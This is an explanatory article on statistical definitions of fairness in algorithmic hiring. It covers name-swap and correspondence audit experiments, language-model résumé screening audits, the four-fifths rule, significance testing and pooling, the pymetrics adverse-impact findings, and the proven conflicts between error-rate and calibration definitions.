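# Fairness in algorithmic hiring: statistical definitions of bias and the use of real names and job roles in audit experiments

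## Hiring algorithms and the name-swap experiment

Algorithmic hiring is the use of software to score, rank or reject job applicants. The software may compare a résumé with a job posting, test applicants through a computer game, or use a large language model trained on huge amounts of text to read an application and answer questions about it. Researchers, regulators and courts have asked whether these tools treat people fairly across race, sex, age and disability.

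Auditors test hiring algorithms for bias in two main ways. They compare the outcomes of real applicants from different groups, or they run a name-swap experiment, in which they submit the same application under different names and compare the decisions. Social scientists were trying versions of this experiment on human employers by 1970. When the applications go to real employers, it is called a correspondence experiment. Recent audits of language models use the same logic, and some reuse the lists of names from those experiments.

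### From application to shortlist

Online applications usually go to an applicant tracking system, software that collects them, builds a profile of each candidate and moves candidates from stage to stage. Screening tools work inside or alongside it. The share of employers using such tools is less certain than commonly cited figures suggest. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) repeats another source's estimate of over 90% for the United States. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) also takes its figure from elsewhere, giving roughly 90% and qualifying it with "allegedly".

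Résumé matching is the most familiar kind of screening. Workday, a vendor, says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises a court filing in which the company described three of its features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch alerts recruiters to past applicants. Workday says each customer turns on and configures these features itself. If so, two employers with the same vendor may screen quite differently.

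Game-based hiring tests don't use résumés. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a vendor whose applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier, a program that sorts people into two classes. The company used the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role being filled as positive examples, and that of random people in its database as negative examples. The classifier gives each new applicant's gameplay a score between 0 and 1. The employer sees "recommend" for scores above 0.5 and "do not recommend" for scores below.

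On average, 41.8% of applications were labelled "do not recommend". Bommasani and colleagues treat that label as equivalent to rejection because a position drew 2,404 applications on average, more than recruiters could feasibly read. This inference will not hold everywhere. Some clients saw three colours or five tiers instead of a yes or no, and the paper cites earlier work on smaller applicant pools in which people ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. Where the inference does hold, a small difference in score, such as 0.49 versus 0.51, can decide whether an applicant reaches a human. A slight shift in one group's scores can therefore lower its selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance to the next stage.

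A language model can play the same role with less preparation. Someone writes a prompt containing the job requirements and the résumé, and asks for a judgment. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested six forms of this judgment: a verdict to advance or reject, a grade on a short scale, a numerical score, a check of each qualification, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of several. A recruiter may still make the final decision under all six, but the output influences which applications the recruiter looks at. Roy and colleagues also cite experimental evidence that biased recommendations change the decisions of the people who review them.

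### How a correspondence experiment works

If a company interviews a smaller share of its Black applicants than of its white applicants, an outsider cannot tell from this alone whether race caused the difference, because the recruiter had information about the applicants that the outsider lacks. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided this problem in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) by using fictitious applicants.

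Bertrand and Mullainathan began with real résumés that people in Boston and Chicago had posted on two job sites, and kept those aimed at sales, administrative, clerical or customer-service work. They removed names and contact details, then adapted each résumé for use in the other city by substituting schools and employers from there. The résumés remained realistic but no longer matched any actual job seeker. They sorted them into a stronger and a weaker pool, and widened the difference by adding details such as volunteering, honours or a foreign language to the stronger ones.

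Bertrand and Mullainathan took first names from Massachusetts birth certificates of 1974 to 1979, choosing names far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested and dropped those that people did not associate with the expected race. Maurice and Jerome, for example, are distinctively Black names by frequency, but many people do not associate them with Black people. A name is thus a cue, something in the application that signals group membership, and it may also signal social background.

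For most newspaper advertisements, the team sent two strong résumés and two weak ones, and randomly gave a Black name to one of each pair and a white name to the other. The same résumé therefore went out under both white and Black names, and over many advertisements the two sets of applications matched in everything but the name. Between July 2001 and May 2002, the team sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 advertisements. Each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality had its own phone number and voicemail box. A voicemail or e-mail from an employer asking for an interview counted as a callback.

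Resumes with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points, or 50% more callbacks. An extra year of work experience raised the chance of a callback by about 0.4 points, so a white-sounding name raised it about as much as eight more years of experience. Better credentials raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

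Bertrand and Mullainathan argue that such a gap in callbacks must mean employers used race. In their argument, an employer ranks every résumé by quality and calls all applicants above some threshold. Because the names were assigned at random, résumés with white-sounding and Black-sounding names rank equally on average, and equal shares of them clear the threshold, wherever it is set and whoever else has applied. A threshold rule that ignores race therefore cannot produce the gap, whether a person or a program applies it.

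"Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" considers a rule that could produce the callback gap without any wish to avoid Black applicants. An employer might want the people it interviews to mirror the general population. If a disproportionate number of its applicants were Black, it would call a smaller share of them. Such an employer would still be using race, and the data fit this explanation poorly. Black workers are underrepresented in managerial occupations, so such a target should favour the few who apply there, yet the gap for managerial jobs was the same as elsewhere. An employer with too many Black applicants should also be selective among them, but callbacks to Black names hardly responded to résumé quality.

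The paper acknowledges limits in the design. The experiment measured callbacks rather than job offers or wages, and it covered only newspaper advertisements, which were just one way to find work. It also reveals little about any single employer, since 83% of the advertisements produced no callback for any applicant.

Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, show how little one employer's callbacks reveal about whether it discriminates. They define a job as discriminating when its long-run callback probability differs between white and Black applicants. An employer might receive two white and two Black applications and call only the white applicants. If race played no part, this would happen in one of every six cases in which an employer calls two of the four. In the Bertrand and Mullainathan data it happened in 34% of such cases, and Kline and Walters estimate that at most 56% of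 the employers calling two applicants were race-blind. Multiplying one sixth by 0.56 and dividing by 0.34 gives at most a 27% chance that the employer was race-blind. That would justify looking more closely at the employer, but would hardly justify accusing it of discrimination.

### Differences between large employers

Researchers need to send many more applications to each company to judge companies individually. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters chose 108 firms, nearly all of them Fortune 500 companies or their subsidiaries, and aimed to apply for 125 entry-level vacancies at each, every one in a different county. They normally sent each vacancy four pairs of applications, with a day or two between pairs. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. The team counted any voicemail,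 e-mail or text message from the employer within 30 days as a response.

| | Boston and Chicago, 2001–02 | 108 large firms, 2019–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 4,870 | 83,643 |
| Contact rate, white names | 9.65% | 25.1% |
| Contact rate, Black names | 6.45% | 23.0% |
| Gap in percentage points | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Gap as a share of the Black rate | 50% | 9% |

The gap in percentage points shrank by about a third, while the proportional gap fell by more than four fifths, largely because the big firms contacted many more applicants overall. Kline and colleagues add that very large employers may be less biased than others.

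Later papers do not always quote the 2.1-point gap correctly. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives it as 1.6 points, conditional on employer and occupation. The original figure comes from a regression that controls for the applicant's sex, age group, club memberships, pronouns and associate degree, as well as the region and the wave of the experiment. The raw difference is almost identical, as expected when names are assigned at random. Controlling for employer and occupation would hardly change it either, because each job received white and Black names in nearly equal numbers. The original study does report a 1.6-point gap, in a regression that lets the effect of each trait differ between white and Black applicants. That gap is for one reference type of applicant, a man under 40 with no associate degree, clubs or pronouns on his résumé. It is unclear whether the later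 paper took its figure from there. The proportional gap also varies between papers. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), by the same three economists, gives it as seven percent fewer contacts for Black names.

The racial gap varied widely between companies. Its standard deviation across firms was 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap itself, and the worst fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black names, using a procedure that limits the expected share of firms wrongly identified to 5%. The average gap between men and women was practically zero, but its standard deviation across firms was 2.7 points because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. An audit that pools many employers or many models can miss this kind of discrimination entirely.

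Software could explain some of this, as 83 of the 108 firms took applications through an outside hiring platform. The racial gap varied much less between platforms than between firms, however, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Kline and colleagues write that platforms explain only 0.1% of the variation across firms, but the decimal point is misplaced, and their own standard deviations imply about 10%. That share is still small enough to support their conclusion that the platforms were not the main driver. Where an employer required a personality test or other assessment, the researchers submitted answers chosen to pass, so the experiment could not detect whether these tests screen out one group more than another.

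### Testing a model instead of an employer

Gao and colleagues applied the design to language models. They took 6,006 real job postings, wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, and asked fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering each candidate a telephone interview. Each model judged 48,048 applications for the racial comparison alone, more than half as many as Kline and colleagues sent in their whole experiment. The design also removed the 30-day wait for callbacks.

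A name-swap experiment can make a tighter comparison with a model than with an employer. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so the paired applications in the field experiment also differed in schools, work history and layout, and were equal only on average. Gao and colleagues could make both résumés in a pair identical apart from the name. An auditor can also test a model with every combination of name and résumé, which would be impossible with an employer. The name lists of the 108-firm experiment yield about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex, so testing one résumé under all of them would take about 2,000 queries for a single posting, which is routine with a model.

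Models can also give repeatable answers. A recruiter's response depends on the time available and the day's other events, so Kline and Walters had to treat each callback as a draw from a fixed probability and assume that an employer judges every application independently. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes chance from a model's choice of words, so that the same query returns the same answer. Bommasani and colleagues used the repeatability of pymetrics's scores to compare many models' decisions about the same people. They had the company run 939 past applicants through 495 of its models, including models for jobs those people never sought, and found that even the least favoured applicant would have received 52 recommendations. No field experiment could have sent a real person's application to that many employers while keeping everything else constant.

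A name-swap test of a model leaves out the real hiring workflow. In Gao's audit, the researchers wrote the prompt, the model assessed one candidate at a time and could answer "yes" for any number of them, and no recruiter read the result. Roy and colleagues argue that an audit should test the configured system, including its screening rules, prompt, answer format and permissions. On that view, a gap in a bare model is evidence about one component. A correspondence experiment has the opposite weakness because it tests the whole process, from web form to telephone call, and cannot show which step produced the gap.

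Some systems are beyond the reach of a name swap altogether. The pymetrics models score game play and never receive the name, so changing it would leave every recommendation as it was, even if one racial group passed far less often than another. Whether such a system is fair depends on what one asks of it. The statistical definitions in use address three questions:

- Are the groups selected equally often?
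- Are errors and scores equally good across groups, so that qualified people face the same risk of rejection and a given score means the same chance of success?
- Is the same application treated the same under another name?

In the Boston and Chicago experiment, selecting both groups equally often was equivalent to treating each application the same under another name, because random assignment had made the two sets of applications alike. Real applicants differ in schooling, experience and where they apply, so a program can ignore names completely and still select one group less often. Experiments with invented applicants cannot evaluate errors or scores, because none of the applicants ever does the job and nobody can tell which rejections were mistakes.

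## Equal selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, holds when every group has the same selection rate. If a tool advances 40% of the men who apply for a job, it must also advance 40% of the women. An auditor needs only each applicant's group and the decision to check this, so an employer's ordinary records can be enough. The definition does not depend on applicants' qualifications.

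Selection rates in real data almost never match exactly, so auditors measure how far apart they are. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) gives formulas for the two usual measures. The statistical parity difference is one group's selection rate minus another's, which is zero at parity. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, which is 1 at parity. If a tool advances 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the difference is 20 percentage points and the impact ratio is 0.60.

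### The rule and its exceptions

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) sets out the four-fifths rule in its 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Federal enforcement agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8, but not a higher one, as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but not age or disability. Their legal standing is now in doubt. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has called their reading of civil rights law unconstitutional, and the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

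The word "generally" allows exceptions in both directions. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact when it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. If 3 of 10 Black applicants and 5 of 10 white applicants pass, the ratio is 0.60, but changing two decisions would erase the gap. In such cases the agencies may consider results over a longer period or from other places that used the same procedure in the same way. A ratio above 0.8 may still count as adverse impact when the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

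Other exceptions concern who applied. Suppose an employer advances 50 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants. It then recruits more widely, attracts another 50 Black applicants, and advances 5 of them. The employer now advances 55 Black applicants instead of 50, but their selection rate drops from 50% to 37% and the impact ratio drops from 1 to 0.73. The guidelines exempt differences that arise because special recruiting made a group's applicants atypical. An employer could also improve its ratio by discouraging people from applying, so the agencies may find adverse impact even when the ratio is above 0.8 if the employer's actions disproportionately discouraged one group.

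Computer scientists often simplify the rule by dividing the minority group's selection rate by the majority group's, a practice Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) criticise in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*. The guidelines compare each group with the one that has the highest rate, which need not be the majority. If 70% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants pass, the simplified formula gives 1.4 and flags no disparity. Under the four-fifths rule, white applicants have an impact ratio of 0.71, which is below the 0.8 threshold. Barach avoids the problem by defining the privileged group as the one with the higher rate.

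### Ratios, differences and chance

The same difference in selection rates can produce very different impact ratios. Selection rates of 2% and 3% differ by one percentage point and give an impact ratio of 0.67, well below the 0.8 threshold. Rates of 97% and 98% also differ by one point, but their ratio is 0.99.

Watkins and colleagues point out that the simplified formula gives a different result again when it is applied to rejections instead of selections. When 2% and 3% of two groups pass, 98% and 97% fail, and the smaller rejection rate divided by the larger is 0.99. When 97% and 98% pass, the rejection rates are 3% and 2%, and the ratio is 0.67. In this second case, someone in the less favoured group is one and a half times as likely to be rejected, but the ratio of selection rates is 0.99, so the four-fifths rule shows almost no disparity.

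This matters most for lenient screens. If every group passes at least 80% of the time, the impact ratio cannot fall below 0.8. A tool could pass all white applicants and 82% of Black applicants and still satisfy the rule, even if everyone it rejected was Black.

The ratio also depends on where an employer sets the cut-off. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves of equal width, with one group's average 0.3 standard deviations below the other's. A cut-off that passes 90% of the higher-scoring group passes 84% of the lower-scoring group, for a ratio of 0.93. A cut-off that passes 50% of the higher-scoring group passes 38% of the other, and the ratio falls to 0.76. At 10%, it is 0.57. The same scores could satisfy the rule for one employer and fail it for another, so an audit of a scoring tool means little without the cut-off the employer uses.

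An auditor also has to judge whether a gap could be due to chance. The usual method is a two-sample z-test, which Bommasani and colleagues used in their study of pymetrics, the vendor of game-based tests. It divides the size of the gap by the gap that chance would typically produce if both groups had the same underlying selection rate:

$$z = \frac{|s_1 - s_2|}{\sqrt{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

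Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two groups' selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are their numbers of applicants, and $\hat{p}$ is the combined selection rate. Chance alone would produce a z of 1.96 or more, in either direction, about 5% of the time. If 30 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants pass, z is 0.20 divided by 0.069, or 2.9. If 3 of 10 and 5 of 10 pass, the ratio of selection rates is still 0.60, but z is only 0.9.

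In large samples, by contrast, a gap can satisfy the four-fifths rule and still be statistically significant. If 4,800 of 10,000 people in one group pass and 5,000 of 10,000 in the other, the ratio is 0.96 but z is 2.8. In the two correspondence experiments on American employers, the callback rates in Boston and Chicago have a ratio of 0.67, below the 0.8 threshold, while the contact rates at the 108 large firms have a ratio of 0.92, well above it. But the experiment at the large firms used more than 80,000 applications, so a gap of that size is very unlikely to be chance. Watkins and colleagues write that courts give significance tests more weight than the 0.8 threshold.

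### Pooling across jobs

All these calculations require a decision about which applications to count together. Suppose an employer fills two jobs with the same screening tool:

| | Black applicants passing | White applicants passing | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Job B | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.17 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 0.91 |

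In job A the impact ratio is far below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant. In job B white applicants do somewhat worse, with an impact ratio of 0.86. Pooling the two jobs gives a ratio of 0.91 and a z of 1.0, so the pooled data pass both the four-fifths rule and the significance test. But the better results for Black applicants in job B don't help those who applied for job A.

Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. For example, a tool might pass 10% of applicants from each group for one job and 50% for another. If 80 of 100 Black applicants apply for the first job and 20 for the second, 18 pass. If 100 white applicants apply in the reverse proportions, 42 pass. The pooled ratio is 0.43, although both groups pass at the same rate within each job. A pooled figure mixes the tool's decisions with people's choices about where to apply, so it can overstate or understate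 the gap within jobs.

The guidelines apply the test to "the total selection process for a job", so selection rates are calculated separately for each job but across all stages of hiring. If the whole process shows no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually examine its parts. Suppose a screening tool passes 40 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants, and interviewers then hire 20 from each group. The final selection rates are equal, but the ratio at the screening stage was 0.67, and hiring algorithms are often used only for screening.

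### What pooling hid at pymetrics

Bommasani and colleagues found this problem in real hiring data. Their records cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled all applications and found no racial differences large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. They then tested each position separately, and counted it as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96.

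| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The correction is needed because testing hundreds of positions will turn up some significant gaps by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the results from least to most likely to be chance and sets a stricter standard for those near the top, so that false alarms should make up no more than 5% of the results it accepts. Bommasani and colleagues use the corrected counts as their main result, but note that the uncorrected counts may be equally relevant to enforcement because the EEOC may choose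 particular employers to investigate.

The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data to test, not of all 1,746. Requiring both a low ratio and a significant gap is also stricter than the guidelines, under which smaller differences can count as adverse impact if they are significant. The test also has little power for positions with few applicants. With 30 applicants in each of two groups and pass rates near 50%, the gap must be about 25 percentage points to reach a z of 1.96. The 82 positions are therefore the clearest cases, and an agency could reasonably look at others.

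Those positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.9% of all applications from people who reported being Black, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the rate of the most selected group in each position, another 11,513 applications would have passed. That is an average gap of 29 percentage points within these positions, compared with 5.8 points between Black and white applicants in the pooled data. For Asian applicants, the corresponding shortfall was 29,320 applications.

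Adverse impact varied by occupation. After correction, 8 of the 48 computer and mathematical positions tested showed adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 2 of 64 in sales. More than half of the positions tested had no occupation code and are missing from these comparisons. Averaging the ratios within an occupation again hid most of the adverse impact, since the average for Black applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

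Bommasani and colleagues also report an "aggregate" impact ratio of 0.839 for Black applicants, which seems to contradict the pooled ratio of 0.90. The 0.839 appears to be an average of the ratios in individual positions, because White applicants have a ratio of 0.962 in the same column, and a pooled ratio for the most selected group would be exactly 1.

Sex made much less difference. Only 17 positions showed adverse impact against women and one against men. When the researchers divided applicants by both race and sex, 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Using more and smaller groups may itself have raised this figure, because the highest group's selection rate then tends to be higher by chance, which lowers the other groups' ratios. White men and white women also had lower average ratios (0.92 and 0.91) than white applicants as a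 whole (0.96).

### Missing race data and games without names

Race was missing for 59.8% of applicants, and 62.4% did not report belonging to any of the four groups in the analysis. Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to underestimate total adverse impact, because they could not count applicants of unknown race or test positions where too few people reported it. They are probably right about the number of people affected. It is less certain that they underestimate the percentage of positions with adverse impact, because employers decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic data, and those that allowed it may have had more or less adverse impact than those that did not.

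The applicants were also spread across the world. Only 16% reported living in the United States, more than half gave no country, and London was the most common city. The racial categories came from the US government, and applicants in Mumbai and California could both report being Asian, so some of the differences by race may reflect differences between countries. The 0.8 threshold is still a benchmark for the size of the gaps, but many of the applicants may have been applying for jobs that American law doesn't cover.

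Pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each model before using it. In a study the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that Pymetrics had constrained them to avoid adverse impact during training. The gaps still appeared, even though no model received applicants' names. Bommasani and colleagues connect this to earlier work on proxies, which are features other than race that correlate with it. If risk-taking or processing speed in the games differs between groups on average, a model that scores one style of play higher will select the groups at different rates.

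Barach found a similar limit in US census records that researchers often use to test fairness methods. He treated an income above $50,000 as equivalent to being advanced, and separated protected features (sex, race and being 40 or over) from features he labelled as merit (education, weekly hours and type of employer). When he corrected the decisions that protected features had changed, the impact ratio rose substantially but stayed below 0.8, because the merit features still contained information about group membership. Census incomes are a poor substitute for hiring decisions, but both involve the same difficulty of separating merit from group membership.

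### Unequal qualifications

The main objection to demographic parity is that groups may differ in relevant qualifications. If 60% of one group's applicants have the licence a job requires and 40% of the other's do, an employer that advances every licensed applicant and no one else produces an impact ratio of 0.67. To reach parity, the employer would have to reject licensed people from one group or advance unlicensed people from the other. On this view, a low ratio shows that the groups fared differently but cannot show that anyone was treated unfairly.

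The pymetrics data cannot settle the matter, because Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability and did not know how well the models predicted success at work. They also could not tell whether another procedure would have served the employers equally well with less adverse impact. They reply that an investigation into discrimination can begin without proof of equal ability, which is consistent with the guidelines. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact can usually justify the procedure by validating it, for example by showing that scores predict job performance or that the test samples important parts of the work. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

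A licence is an easy case because the job plainly requires it. Most hiring criteria are further from the work, and the measured qualification may be biased or irrelevant. If a manager rates one group's work too harshly, a test that predicts those ratings will look valid. The guidelines' technical standards in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000) therefore require employers to take particular care that a performance measure is relevant and fair when groups differ on it. Employers must also keep test scores out of the performance judgments they use to validate the test, since a manager who knows that a new hire scored badly may rate that person lower.

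This reply applies to Pymetrics's models because they were built to find applicants who resemble an employer's current staff. An applicant can resemble current staff without being good at the job, and if past hiring favoured one group, the resemblance may include traits that are common in that group but useless at work. The same doubt applies to outcomes in the census records, where 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women had high incomes. A model that predicted income perfectly would therefore have an impact ratio of 0.36 for women. Some of the income gap reflects differences in hours and occupations, and some may reflect the discrimination an auditor is trying to detect.

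This reply only partly answers the objection, because some differences in qualifications are real and relevant, and selection rates cannot distinguish them from those that are not. A high ratio does not show that hiring is fair, either. An employer could choose carefully among white applicants and at random among Black applicants, and still have identical selection rates for both groups. Qualified Black applicants would lose places to unqualified ones, and the Black employees it hired would perform worse on average, which might seem to justify preferring white applicants the next time.

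## Equal error rates, reliable scores and missing outcomes

An employer can select applicants from two groups at the same rate and still make many more mistakes about one group. Several definitions of fairness compare these mistakes between groups. An auditor needs to know both the decision on each applicant and whether that person would have done the job well to fully check whether an employer meets these definitions.

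Suppose two groups, A and B, have 100 applicants each. In group A, 50 applicants would do the job well, and in group B, 30 would. These shares, 50% and 30%, are the groups' base rates. A screening tool then sorts the applicants as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Capable, selected | 40 | 24 |
| Capable, rejected | 10 | 6 |
| Not capable, selected | 10 | 6 |
| Not capable, rejected | 40 | 64 |

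The tool selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B, so the impact ratio is 0.60. This is evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule. Whether the tool is fair by the other definitions depends on which errors one counts.

### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

In the formulas below, $Y=1$ means that an applicant would do the job well, $D=1$ means that the tool selects the applicant, and $G$ is the applicant's group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined equal opportunity as

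$$\Pr(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = \Pr(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

Each side is a true positive rate, the share of capable applicants whom the tool selects. In the example, the tool selects 40 of 50 capable applicants in group A and 24 of 30 in group B. Both rates are 80%, so a capable applicant has the same chance of selection in either group and the tool satisfies equal opportunity. Barach uses the difference between the two rates as a measure of bias, which would be zero here.

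Equalized odds requires the same equality for applicants who would not do the job well:

$$\Pr(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = \Pr(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=B) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

For $y=0$, each side is a false positive rate. The tool selects 10 of the 50 unsuitable applicants in group A (20%) and 6 of the 70 in group B (8.6%). The rate for group A is more than twice as high, so the tool fails equalized odds.

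Hardt and his co-authors proposed these definitions as alternatives to demographic parity. A tool that predicted performance perfectly would always satisfy both definitions, but it would violate demographic parity whenever base rates differed. They also argued that equalized odds gives employers a reason to improve their predictions. If a tool is accurate only for the majority, the employer cannot make full use of that accuracy until the tool predicts equally well for the minority, so the employer gains by collecting better information about the minority.

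Their method corrects an existing tool by setting a separate cut-off for each group and sometimes making some decisions at random. This requires data on each applicant's group, and two people with the same score can receive different decisions because they belong to different groups.

### Predictive parity and calibration

Employers usually look at the matter from the other end. They know whom the tool recommended and want to know how far to trust the recommendation. Predictive parity holds when the share of selected applicants who are capable is the same in both groups:

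$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid D=1, G=A) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid D=1, G=B)$$

This share is the positive predictive value. In the example, it is 40 of 50 in one group and 24 of 30 in the other, again 80% in both. A recruiter therefore has no reason to trust a recommendation less when the applicant comes from group B, which also protects those applicants from being second-guessed.

Calibration extends this to every score $s$ that a tool can give:

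$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=A) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=B)$$

Chouldechova (2017) uses this version in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) also require the score to equal the chance of success, so that in each group 70% of the people who score 0.7 do well. They point out that without calibration, anyone using the scores has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group.

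The tool in the example has only two scores, "select" and "reject". In both groups, 80% of selected applicants are capable. But 10 of the 50 rejected applicants in group A are capable (20%), compared with 6 of the 70 in group B (8.6%). The tool satisfies predictive parity, which compares only selected applicants, but it isn't calibrated, because a "reject" means a different chance of being capable in each group.

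### Why the definitions conflict

The example tool meets equal opportunity and predictive parity but misses equalized odds, and simple arithmetic explains why. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates, and PPV its positive predictive value. Out of $n$ applicants, $np$ are capable and the tool selects $np \times \text{TPR}$ of them. For each capable person selected, it also selects $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ people who are not capable. Dividing their number by the $n(1-p)$ applicants who are not capable gives the identity that Chouldechova used:

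$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

With TPR and PPV both at 80%, the last two factors multiply to 0.2 in each group. The first factor is 50/50 = 1 in group A and 30/70 = 0.43 in group B, so the false positive rates must be 20% and 8.6%. No change to the tool's design can equalize the false positive rates while TPR and PPV stay at 80% in both groups.

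An employer could raise group B's false positive rate to 20% by selecting 14 of its 70 unsuitable applicants instead of 6. The tool would then meet equalized odds, but only 24 of the 38 people selected from group B (63%) would be capable. The impact ratio would rise to 0.76, still below 0.8. To reach demographic parity, the employer would have to select 50 people from group B, of whom at most 30 could be capable.

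The conflict disappears in two cases. One is when the base rates are equal, because the first factor is then the same in both groups. The other is when the tool never selects an unsuitable applicant, because both false positive rates are then zero.

Kleinberg and his co-authors proved a similar result for scores. They combined calibration with two balance conditions: capable people must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who are not capable. Call these averages $x$ and $y$. In a calibrated system each group's average score equals its base rate, so in the example

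$$0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3$$

The only solution is $x=1$ and $y=0$, so every capable applicant scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. When base rates differ, therefore, only perfect prediction can satisfy all three conditions. The result applies to both human judgments and software because it does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores.

Both papers grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that the two findings are compatible. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so an equally reliable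 label had to produce unequal error rates.

How much this matters in practice depends on how exact the equality has to be. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can nearly meet all three conditions only if it is close to one of the exceptions, but their theorem does not specify how close it must be. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners often accept gaps of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points, and that many models then satisfy several definitions at once, even when base rates differ moderately. Their experiments on five datasets suggest that finding such models can be easier when there are few places to fill.

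A stricter version of the example tool confirms them. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, with the same base rates as before, and the tool selects half of the capable people in each. It also wrongly selects 25 of the 500 unsuitable applicants in group A (5%) and 21 of the 700 in group B (3%). Among those selected, 91% are capable in group A and 88% in group B, so no rate differs between the groups by much more than three points. But this tool is also far more accurate than the original. A capable applicant in group A is ten times as likely to pass as an unsuitable one, compared with four times in the original example. The impact ratio is still only 0.62, so tolerating small gaps in error rates does little to make similar error rates compatible with equal selection.

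### Outcomes nobody sees

Chouldechova could calculate error rates because her data recorded whether defendants at every level of risk reoffended within two years. Employers have no such record, since they never learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

In the example, the employer would eventually learn that 24 of the 30 people selected from group B did well, but not that 6 of the 70 it rejected were capable. If 24 of those 70 had been capable, the tool would have missed half of the group's capable applicants, and the employer's records would look the same. The employer can therefore use its records to check predictive parity, but not equal opportunity or equalized odds. Even the check of predictive parity is incomplete for a screening tool, because interviewers turn away some of the people the tool advances.

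Performance ratings can also be biased. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) reviews research in which stereotypes about competence lowered supervisors' ratings of women and Black employees. Ratings can also depend on personal relationships with managers, which puts employees at a disadvantage if few managers share their background. If managers wrongly gave poor ratings to 6 of the 24 capable people hired from group B, the group's measured success rate would be 60% instead of 80%. The tool would then seem too lenient towards group B, and an employer might respond by requiring higher scores from the group's applicants.

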